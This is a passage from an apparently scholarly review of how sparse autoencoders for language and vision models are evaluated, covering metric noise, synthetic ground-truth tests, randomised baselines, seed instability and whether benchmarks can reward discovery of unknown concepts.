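Better judges don't necessarily change the ranking of SAEs. *C2R* reports that GPT-5-mini's judgments matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74, and that its scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 with GPT-5's. How researchers set up the test may matter more than which SAE they test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow (2026)* attributes most of the variance in automated interpretability scores to choices about the setup.

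In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) generate a description from a latent's decoder direction instead of from texts that activate the latent. They insert the direction into a language model and fine-tune the model's later layers to describe it. They report that this works on latents absent from the training data and on separately trained SAEs. A researcher could then get a first description without collecting activating texts, but would still need those texts, or an intervention, to check it.

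### Does the metric penalise unfamiliar concepts?

The metric clearly doesn't work against the most modest kind of discovery, in which a familiar concept is an unexpected answer to the researcher's question. Surprise counted as an unknown concept in the headline example, but a language model can describe it as easily as any other emotion. The metric doesn't use the researcher's question, so it can't penalise a concept for being an unexpected answer. One could still object that it works against other kinds of discovery, because a language model will struggle to describe a concept nobody has thought of.

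The objection is stronger for variables that are hard to recognise in short passages. Paulo and colleagues gave their language model 32-token examples and expected the method to do badly on latents that depend on longer contexts. SAEBench's 128-token limit could cause the same problem for a variable such as whether a character's story has changed since the previous chapter. The language model might describe this variable badly even though the idea is simple.

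Other latents are hard to describe from the texts that activate them but easy to describe from their effects. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6, yet turning it up made the model write words associated with reputation. Across the latents that Paulo and colleagues tested, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. A low score therefore does not prove that a latent is noise. This only weakly supports the objection, though, because reputation is a familiar concept and the low score came from testing for it in input texts rather than in the model's output.

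None of these studies compares latents for familiar concepts with latents for equally real but unfamiliar ones. The evidence supports only the claim that the metric gives low scores to latents whose activations a language model can't predict from a short description. These could include concepts new to humans, but they also include noise, mixtures of unrelated patterns and ordinary concepts that need more context. Low scores matter most if researchers discard those latents without looking at them, because any new concept among them is then lost rather than just undervalued in an average.

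A defender of the metric could reply that a discovery nobody can describe is of little use. The independent check in the headline example requires a label, so a researcher can't use it on a latent that fires on a thousand passages for no reason anyone can state. Since her time is limited, ranking latents by how well their descriptions work is a reasonable way to decide what to read first.

But a good description may come only after further study, as it did for the "toxic persona" latent. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero experiment learned from chess positions that illustrated the concepts, so a concept can be useful to people before anyone can describe it well. A latent with a low interpretability score but a large, repeatable effect on the model deserves further study.

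## How reliable are the scores themselves?

A score can guide the choice between SAEs only if it stays about the same when someone repeats the test and rises when an SAE gets better. Chanin, a SAEBench co-author, checked for both properties in six of its evaluations: sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP), automated interpretability, RAVEL and sae-probes, the version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

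### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The SAE was the same every time, so any difference between the runs is noise. The fourth column gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean:

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Variation | Smallest reliable gap |
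|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

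The last column applies when a researcher tests two SAEs once each. A smaller gap between their scores could easily be noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, so he multiplied by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

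If one SAE scores 0.10 on TPP with 50 latents deleted and another scores 0.15, the gap of 0.05 is well below the required 0.083, even though the second score is 50% higher. The problem is worse with 20 latents deleted, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues mainly report. The mean score in that setting was 0.045 and the standard deviation was 0.016, so the required gap is about 0.063, which is larger than the mean score.

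The amount of noise depends on the SAE. With 20 latents deleted, TPP varied by 14% on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B but by only 3.5% on one for GPT-2 Small. Chanin therefore recommends recalculating the threshold for a new SAE when the comparison matters.

### Scores that fall as training continues

A steady score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin then trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. Most scores rose, but SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs when the tests deleted 50 or more latents. With 10 latents deleted, TPP rose, while SCR still fell on the BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

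Chanin argues that this can't be right, because it implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. That slightly overstates the implication, because he measured the trends only after the first 100 million tokens, and in a separate check an SAE with random weights scored almost zero on both metrics with 10 latents deleted. Also, longer training might really make an SAE worse at separating concepts, for example if narrow latents gradually replace broad ones. The training curves can't rule this out, because nobody knows how good the SAEs were at each stage.

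### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers who develop SAEs usually compare small variations on one design. Chanin imitated this with four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested groups they used at each training step. He trained each version three times with different seeds and scored every SAE at several checkpoints. He then estimated how much of the variation in each score came from the version, how much from the training seed and how much from the choice of checkpoint:

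| Metric | Version | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, Disentangle score | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 20 latents deleted | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations of pure noise, the version's share exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand times. It exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 scores. Two of those came from sae-probes and one from RAVEL. Chanin groups the other four as reconstruction metrics, although one of them measures the fraction of latents that ever fire.

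For nine of the scores, including sparse probing with $k = 1$, each of the three seeds gave a different winner, but Chanin points out that three random picks from four versions would all differ about 38% of the time. The agreement between metrics is a better indication of reliability. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 on the four SAEs from the training test, which differed a lot, and only 0.08 on the similar ones.

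The four versions may be about equally good, in which case a metric that doesn't separate them isn't wrong. Their order by reconstruction error was the same with every seed, but they could differ consistently in reconstruction without differing in anything else. Even so, if a researcher trains each version once and picks the one with the highest SCR score, the choice depends mostly on the random seed.

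### Synthetic activations with known features

Testing whether a metric rewards the right SAE requires activations whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates such activations from 16,384 invented features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, a program selects which features are present, gives each one a strength, and adds up their directions. A typical sample has about 34 active features.

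Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to copy several properties of language. A few features are common and most are rare, and some tend to occur together. The features include 10,880 that belong to 128 trees, in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can appear only alongside a more general one, such as "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a real language model also has more features than any SAE has latents.

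The ground-truth features make two scores possible. GT-MCC is the average cosine similarity between the directions of latents and true features, after each latent is paired with a different feature to maximize total similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions along the same line and 0 for directions at right angles. GT-F1 is the average F1 when each latent is treated as a detector of the feature it matches best.

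A latent can point in nearly the right direction and still be wrong half the times it fires. Suppose the true features are French, with direction (1, 0), and recipes, with direction (0, 1), and an SAE has one latent along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). Their similarities to French and recipes are 1 and 0.8, so GT-MCC, the average, is 0.9. Suppose also that the first latent fires on exactly the French tokens, while the second fires on all ten recipe tokens and on ten French tokens unrelated to recipes. The first latent has an F1 of 1. The second has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, and the average F1 is 0.83.

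On this data, Matryoshka SAEs did best on both kinds of score, although they reconstructed poorly. Their GT-F1 peaked at about 0.88, while supervised linear probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the data contained enough information to detect those features more accurately. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained, had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed better but matched the features less well. This is the clearest evidence so far that an SAE can improve its reconstruction without getting better at finding true features.

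### Which scores track the truth?

Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data, using five architectures at seven levels of L0, and built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests. A sparse-probing task might ask whether feature 1,347 is active. Other tasks combine features, because a human concept such as "starts with L" may correspond to one feature for the capital and another for the lower-case letter. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and the two ground-truth scores:

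| Test | Setting | With GT-MCC | With GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | $k = 1$ | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | $k = 16$ | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | $k = 16$ | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 latents deleted | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 latents deleted | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 latents deleted | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 latents deleted | −0.64 | −0.42 |

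Chanin uses a generous standard, counting a metric as valid if it rises with either ground-truth score. Sparse probing passes. TPP fails with 10 latents deleted. With 500 deleted, it rises with GT-MCC but falls as GT-F1 rises. SCR with 500 latents deleted gives lower scores to better SAEs.

With 10 latents deleted, SCR scores some trained SAEs above a perfect one. Chanin built a perfect SAE by copying the first 4,096 true features and their exact values, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it. Apart from this result, SCR looks about as valid as sparse probing at that setting. The fixed number of deletions may be the cause. If a perfect SAE keeps the unwanted cue in one or two latents, the test also deletes eight or nine that represent something else.

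Sparse probing can hardly distinguish a fairly good SAE from a mediocre one when both score near the maximum. On single features with $k = 16$, nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate, even though their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics he tested. The case against TPP is strong because it is noisy and tracks the ground truth poorly. SCR with few deletions has a more mixed record. Its correlation with GT-MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed the synthetic data. But each variation had only five trained SAEs, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90.

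This affects the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were two of the five SAEBench metrics on which they led. They also came first in the synthetic results, which don't rely on either metric. However, Matryoshka SAEs are designed to protect general concepts from specific ones, and two thirds of the synthetic features belong to hierarchies of general and specific concepts, so the synthetic data suit them.

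Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL in this way, because the first needs real text and the second needs a real language model. RAVEL's scores vary little between runs, which shows that it is repeatable but not that it ranks SAEs correctly. He left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific fault, the unlearning test because it needs chat models, and AxBench because it is a general test of steering. The tests of training and similar SAEs used only Gemma-2-2B, and he judged validity against a dataset that he helped design.

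### SAEs with random parts

A cheaper check is to damage an SAE on purpose and see which scores notice. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder, so each latent fired exactly as before but had another latent's direction. He also made an SAE with random weights and the same L0. He used fewer datasets and latents than usual, so these scores are comparable only with one another:

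| SAE | Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | sae-probes, $k = 5$ | Automated interpretability | SCR, 10 latents deleted | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling barely changed the first three scores, because they depend only on when a latent fires. They therefore don't show that the latent will work for steering, or that its direction is something the model represents. The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 that a judge would get by answering "no" every time.

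Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turned this kind of check into a larger study. Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model, whereas this study kept the model intact and randomised part of the SAE. It used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder gives every latent a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts only when the latents fire.
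- The frozen encoder fixes the random weights that decide what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the threshold for firing and the latent's direction.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

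| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing, and that good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

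"Match" here means that the best of the three baselines came close on each test, though which baseline was best varied by test. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, across several layers, models and architectures. Each comparison had only three seeds per SAE, so the remaining cases aren't evidence that the two perform equally well. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on RAVEL, about what an edit that does nothing would get, so a tie there is weak evidence of a match.

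The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any latent. But this rules out only an exact match. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $f$ is a feature at right angles to it, the latent may move to

$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which has length 1, a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02. The latent can therefore learn a good deal about the feature, and its encoder is free to learn the rest. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still permits a similarity of 0.31. RAVEL then fell to 0.681 and sparse probing to 0.637.

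The fairest baseline for each test randomises what the test depends on. Sparse probing depends on when latents fire, so the frozen decoder's good score is unsurprising, and the frozen encoder is the better comparison. It scored 0.638, against 0.721 for the fully trained SAE. RAVEL writes latents back into the model, so directions matter, and SAEs with random directions scored 0.554, against 0.720 for fully trained ones. Training clearly improves scores on both tests.

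An absolute score, such as 0.70 on sparse probing, is still hard to interpret without knowing what an SAE with random parts scores on the same test. A random guess gets 0.5 on sparse probing, so the frozen encoder achieved over 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing without learning what its latents respond to. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that having many latents helps, because among tens of thousands some will correlate with any concept by chance. Roughly 30% of the frozen encoder's latents also had interpretability scores above 0.7, on a test where half the passages activate the latent.

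### How many true features do SAEs recover?

Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery directly. They put 3,200 synthetic features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When features varied in frequency, as they do in language, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This agrees with the evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet that SAEs lack latents for rare concepts.

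When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. But TopK had no such advantage over its own frozen baselines on Gemma-2-2B, so Korznikov and colleagues regard its success as an artefact of the simple setting.

The low percentages depend heavily on how crowded the space is. By Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's approximation, directions overlap about two and a half times as much with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions as they do in SynthSAEBench. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions systematically, with about 60 active features in 768 dimensions. The average similarity between a TopK SAE's directions and the true ones was 0.98 with around 3,000 equally common features, but 0.18 with around 12,000. Making the frequencies more unequal also lowered recovery. They think this could explain why some earlier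 studies reported success and others failure. Since nobody knows which setting resembles a real language model, the 7–9% is not an estimate of how much SAEs find in practice.

### Latents that change with the seed

We have no list of a real model's true features, but we can train an SAE on the model twice and check whether the same latents appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

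Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M from different random seeds, shared only 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the share was 30%. The share was lower for SAEs that were wider or had a higher L0, and it rose with longer training. Standard ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found over 90% of latents shared. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs had started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs is weaker evidence than it would be if their seeds differed.

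Latents that appeared in more SAEs were easier to describe on average, but many unshared ones had good descriptions too. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

A latent missing from the second SAE doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE has lost the information. One SAE may have a single latent for French recipes, while another uses a broad latent for French and another for recipes. Paulo and Belrose therefore treat an SAE's latents as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses.

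More recently, Choi and colleagues tried to make the result repeatable by dropping the encoder and searching separately for the sparse combination of directions that best fits each activation. Their method recovered almost all the true features in each of their 16 synthetic settings. On four vision and language models, its directions were 17.6% more consistent between seeds than the average for six kinds of SAE, and its activation values were 35.9% more consistent. Consistency between seeds doesn't settle Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger method might find features the model can't use.

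Choi and colleagues also report that, in their synthetic data, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with the recovery of true directions and 0.99 with the recovery of true activation values. This is encouraging because researchers can measure agreement on real models. But the correlations pool easy and hard settings, and easy settings raise both agreement and recovery, so the correlations could be weaker among methods tested on the same data. Consistency alone is also not enough, because principal component analysis gives essentially the same answer every time, and SAEBench found its components much harder to interpret than SAE latents.

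### Confirming a find that may not come back

Suppose a researcher finds a surprising latent, retrains the SAE and can't find the latent again. This doesn't weaken a claim about the data, such as the one about surprise and clicks, because she can test that without the SAE. But if she claims that the model represents a variable, a single SAE is her only evidence until an experiment on the model confirms the claim.

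Checking whether a latent reappears in another SAE is of limited use. Two SAEs trained on the same text can pick up the same quirk in it, and keeping only the latents that reappear would discard some of the most interesting ones. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that the latents that fired most often tended to appear in all of them, while those that fired least often tended to appear in only one. The pattern was less regular for latents that fired at intermediate rates, but keeping only repeatable latents would still disproportionately discard those for rare concepts.

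Instability can help researchers who are looking for unexpected concepts. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others, and this share fell only slowly as they added SAEs. A researcher can therefore train several SAEs and read the latents that are new in each, as long as she treats them as leads to check.

The synthetic tests do little to reward that kind of search. Chanin assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. Some sparse-probing tasks combine a common feature with one of the 12,288 rarer ones, but the tasks that use only rarer features serve as a negative control, to catch metrics that respond to features the SAE hasn't learned. TPP also did badly on this control. With 10 latents deleted, its correlation with GT-MCC was 0.42 on the rarer features and −0.03 on the features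 the SAE was expected to have learned. GT-MCC itself compares latents with all 16,384 features, so a latent that matched a rare feature would count exactly as much as one that matched the most common feature.

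## Why does none of these metrics score discovery?

None of the metrics described so far checks whether an SAE has returned an unknown concept. The table lists what people supply for each metric, what the SAE has to provide, and the most that a high score supports:

| Metric | What people supply | What the SAE must provide | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Ordinary text | Rebuilt activations | The model predicts text almost as well from the rebuilt activations |
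| Automated interpretability | Ordinary text and a language model as judge | Latents with a describable pattern | Short descriptions predict when the sampled latents fire |
| Sparse probing | Labelled texts for 35 tasks | One to five latents per task | A few latents detect those concepts |
| Absorption | Words labelled by first letter | Main latents for each letter | The main latents hold most of what the SAE represents about first letters |
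| SCR | Texts with two labels | Latents for the unwanted cue | Deleting a few latents removes a cue that someone has named |
| TPP | Texts sorted into ten classes | Latents for each class | Deleting one class's latents mainly affects that class |
| RAVEL | Entities with listed attributes | Latents for a trained mask to swap | One listed attribute can change while the others stay the same |
| Unlearning | Text and questions on a subject, plus general material | 10 or 20 latents that fire mainly on the subject | Suppressing them makes the model fail those questions, with little harm to four other subjects |
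| AxBench detection | A concept's name and labelled texts | The latent with that label | The latent separates texts with the concept from texts without it |
| AxBench steering | A concept's name and some instructions | The direction of that latent | Adding the direction brings the concept into fluent, relevant answers |

For eight of the ten metrics, people choose the concepts, classes or subject before the test begins. The other two need only ordinary text, but their scores don't depend on whether anyone expected the concepts that turn up.

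### Two SAEs with the same score

A score based on a list of concepts is typically an average over the list:

$$S = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s_c,$$

where $C$ is the list, $|C|$ is its length, and $s_c$ is how well the SAE does on concept $c$. A concept outside the list has no term in the sum. If two SAEs do equally well on every concept in $C$, they get the same score, however much they differ on everything else.

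Suppose two SAEs have identical latents for the 35 sparse-probing tasks. In the first, many of the remaining latents respond to variables that nobody expected the model to represent. In the second, the remaining latents respond to jumbles of unrelated text. If none of the remaining latents is selected for a task, sparse probing gives both SAEs the same score, even though only the first would help someone looking for unexpected variables.

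Newer evaluations can have the same structure. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, a 2026 study of bird photographs, finds the group of latents that best matches each annotated attribute, computes an F1 score for each match, and averages over the attributes. It is more careful than many earlier evaluations because it subtracts the score of an untrained SAE and checks the matches on pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird's belly changing from plain to striped. But a latent for a visual pattern that no annotator listed still adds nothing to the score.

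Loss recovered and automated interpretability have no list, so this argument doesn't apply to them. They don't score discovery because detecting a missed concept requires some record of what there was to find, and neither metric has one. Loss recovered hardly changes when a rare concept is missing, and the judge in automated interpretability is shown only latents that the SAE already has.

### How many latents the tests use

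The list-based tests also use few latents at their usual settings. For an SAE with 65,536 latents, these are the most that each test can use at the setting shown:

| Test | Calculation | Latents | Share of the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 35 tasks × 5 | 175 | 0.27% |
| TPP, 20 latents deleted per class | 10 classes × 20 | 200 | 0.31% |
| SCR, 20 latents deleted per pair | 8 pairs × 20 | 160 | 0.24% |
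| Unlearning, one setting | 20 | 20 | 0.03% |
| Automated interpretability | Random sample | 1,000 | 1.53% |

The true numbers are probably lower, because one latent can serve several tasks. Four of the SCR pairs remove gender and the other four remove sentiment, so their latents are likely to overlap. With $k = 1$, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues focus on, sparse probing uses at most 35 latents, or 0.05%. SAEBench also deletes up to 500 latents at a time in TPP and SCR. TPP could then use as many as 5,000 latents, or 7.6%, but Karvonen and colleagues consider 500 too many for a person to analyse.

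RAVEL and the absorption score can involve many more latents. RAVEL's mask may copy any latent, and the absorption score counts any latent that contributes along the probe's direction. But a latent affects RAVEL's score only through the listed attributes, and the absorption score only through the first letters of words.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that "our supervised metrics examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents". They attribute this limitation to the shortage of concepts with reliable labels and say it doesn't affect unsupervised metrics such as automated interpretability. They also concede the benchmark may miss insights that researchers gain from studying latents by hand.

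Testing more latents would not solve the problem, because a latent for an unexpected concept would count as much as one for commas even if the judge scored all 65,536.

### The argument that SAEs are for unknown concepts

If the metrics don't measure discovery, poor scores on them may be weak evidence about whether SAEs are good at it, as Peng and colleagues argue in their ICML 2026 position paper. They point out that the best-known negative results come from tasks that take a concept as input and detect, steer or unlearn it. In the positive results they discuss, which are the headline study and the experiments on rhyme and addition, the concept is an output.

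They give reasons why an SAE might fail at one kind of task and succeed at the other. Probes, prompts and other methods already work well for acting on a concept that someone has named, but these methods are less suited to listing candidates that nobody has named. An SAE provides a list short enough to search and precise enough to be informative. If the "rabbit" unit had responded to all animals, for example, it would have been hard to tell whether the model had planned its rhyme.

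Their other reason is that errors do less harm in discovery, because researchers can check what they find afterwards. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 headlines express surprise, and that a latent fires on 120 of those and on 30 others. As a detector of surprise, it misses 40% of cases, and no later step corrects this. Suppose also that surprising headlines get 15 clicks on average and the others get 10, whether or not the latent fires. The headlines on which it fires then average 14 clicks and the rest about 10.5, so the latent still predicts clicks. Once a language model has labelled the latent "surprise", people can mark which of the 1,000 headlines express surprise and measure the full gap of 5 clicks.

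This reasoning holds for false leads, because the check will expose them, but not for concepts the SAE has missed. If the latent had fired on only two of the 200 headlines, it probably wouldn't have stood out, and nobody would have thought to mark the headlines for surprise. So an unreliable SAE can still produce reliable finds, but it may not find most of what is there.

### Does the distinction hold up?

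Peng and colleagues openly drew their distinction after seeing the results, since their stated aim is to reconcile findings that seemed to conflict. But a distinction chosen to fit a handful of studies may fit them by accident. Rajiv Movva is also a lead author of both the position paper and the headline study, which is one of the paper's two main positive cases.

The studies differ in other ways that might explain the results. The negative ones compared SAEs with strong alternatives. The headline method also beat several rivals. But for the rhyme and addition findings, Peng and colleagues cite later checks that confirmed them, not evidence that an SAE found them more easily than another method would have.

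Some cases also fit the distinction poorly. Peng and colleagues count unlearning as a known-concept task, although the user names only a subject and the latents are chosen by comparing two corpora. SHIFT, which repairs a biased classifier, seems to fit both categories, because a person has to recognise the unwanted cue among the latents before deleting it. Peng and colleagues also note that positive results with known concepts are becoming more common, especially when researchers take cost into account. These exceptions don't refute their claim, which is about where SAEs have a comparative advantage.

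A better test is whether SAEs outperform other methods at finding unknown concepts. Beating probes would not settle this, because a probe needs a named concept and so can't find unknown ones. Kantamneni and colleagues give one reason to doubt that SAEs would pass this test, since simple methods did about as well as SAEs at revealing spurious correlations and faulty labels in their datasets.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, ran a direct comparison. Model diffing is the search for unexpected differences between two models, for instance between two versions of a chatbot. They gave 1,000 prompts from real users to both models in a pair and analysed the answers in two ways:

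- In the SAE method, a third model with an SAE reads the answers. The method selects the latents whose firing rates differ most between the two models' answers and turns them into descriptions in plain language.
- In the baseline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method then groups similar differences and has a language model summarise each group.

Neither method needs a list of concepts. The researchers tested the resulting claims on answers to 500 new prompts. They measured how often the described behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often it appeared in the predicted model. They also had three language models rate how interesting and how abstract each claim was.

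They studied three pairs of models. One pair was a Qwen model and a version trained on risky financial advice, another was a Gemma model and a version trained to assume that the user is female, and the third was two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Some of the differences have a known cause or a size that the researchers measured separately:

| Difference | Measured size | SAE method | Language-model baseline |
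|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained Qwen gives harmful advice | Built in by training | Found | Found |
| Retrained Qwen gives much shorter answers | 496 tokens down to 68 | Missed | Found |
| Retrained Gemma assumes a female user | Built in by training | Missed | Missed |
| Newer Gemini uses more tables | 0.7% up to 13.9% | Found, as more pipe and hyphen characters | Found, as more tables |
| Newer Gemini uses more equations | 5.2% up to 11.1% | Found | Only implied |

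Overall, the two methods were about equal on accuracy, frequency and interest. The baseline's claims were more abstract, and a larger share of them usually held up on the answers they came from. The SAE was better at picking up specific tokens and formatting, while the baseline was better at describing broad changes in behaviour. On this task, SAEs had no general advantage over a simpler way to search for unknowns.

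The comparison tested finding patterns in text, because the SAE belonged to a model that read the answers, not to either of the models under study. It therefore doesn't show whether SAEs are the best way to find unexpected variables inside a model. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the Gemma model's internals might have revealed its assumption about gender, which rarely affected the answers. They also acknowledge that their scores cover only the differences a method reports, not how many real differences it missed.

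SAEs do better against older unsupervised methods. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, without using any labels. They then checked whether its latents matched the categories in ADE20K, a separate collection of images in which people have labelled objects and regions. They did the same for k-means, which sorts activations into clusters, principal component analysis, and SemiNMF, which describes each activation as a sum of learned parts:

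| Method | Mean average precision | Purity of the 16 strongest matches | Share of categories covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 0.795 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 0.093 | 0.612 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 0.696 | 7.9% |
| ReLU SAE | 0.224 | 0.748 | 26.4% |

Average precision measures how well a latent ranks image patches with the object above patches without it. A category counts as covered if at least one latent scores 0.3 or higher. The SAE covered more than three times as many categories as the next-best methods, though k-means had the purest matches.

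The SAE had 16,384 latents that could match a category, compared with 256 principal components. Part of its lead may come from this larger pool, which makes a good match by chance more likely. The bird study subtracts the score of an untrained SAE for this reason. But k-means had 16,384 clusters and covered very few categories, so a large pool alone isn't enough to cover many.

The evidence on how well SAEs find unknown concepts is mixed. They have beaten older unsupervised methods on images and several rivals on headlines, but they only matched a language model at describing how two models' answers differ. Peng and colleagues are right that failure at probing or steering doesn't imply failure at discovery. The stronger claim, that SAEs are "especially powerful" for discovery, needs more comparisons with other methods that can find unknown concepts.

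### Are known concepts a fair sample?

Beattie and colleagues hid known concepts from an SAE during training and checked whether it recovered them. They explain that they used known concepts because a truly new finding has no ground truth to compare with. They describe this recovery as a prerequisite for discovery and leave the search for unknown phenomena to future work.

The same reasoning is also the best defence of SAEBench and AxBench. SAE training uses no list of concepts, so it doesn't treat "French" differently just because a benchmark includes it. Whether a concept is known or unknown depends on the person using the SAE. An SAE with good latents for most of the concepts that people can check may well have good latents for many that they can't.

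If the known concepts were a random sample, the low share of latents tested would not matter much. Suppose an SAE had good latents for 28 of 35 randomly chosen concepts, or 80%. The usual 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, which is rough but informative. Opinion polls work the same way with a far smaller share of voters.

A small experiment in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives this defence some direct support. Removing all images of tench, a kind of fish, from an SAE's training data had little effect on how well the SAE's units captured the image classes overall, including tench. The paper suggests that SAEs may be able to learn, or at least detect, concepts absent from their training data. However, the overall result could hide a decline for tench. The researchers also used tench images after training to pick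 the matching unit, which nobody could do for a concept they didn't know about.

The main problem with the defence is that nobody chose the concepts at random. SAEBench's probing tasks come from five existing datasets, which can include a concept only if someone has named it and collected enough labelled examples. SAEBench also builds each task so that at least a fifth of its texts are positive examples. RAVEL and the unlearning test narrow the selection further by keeping only material on which the model already answers reliably.

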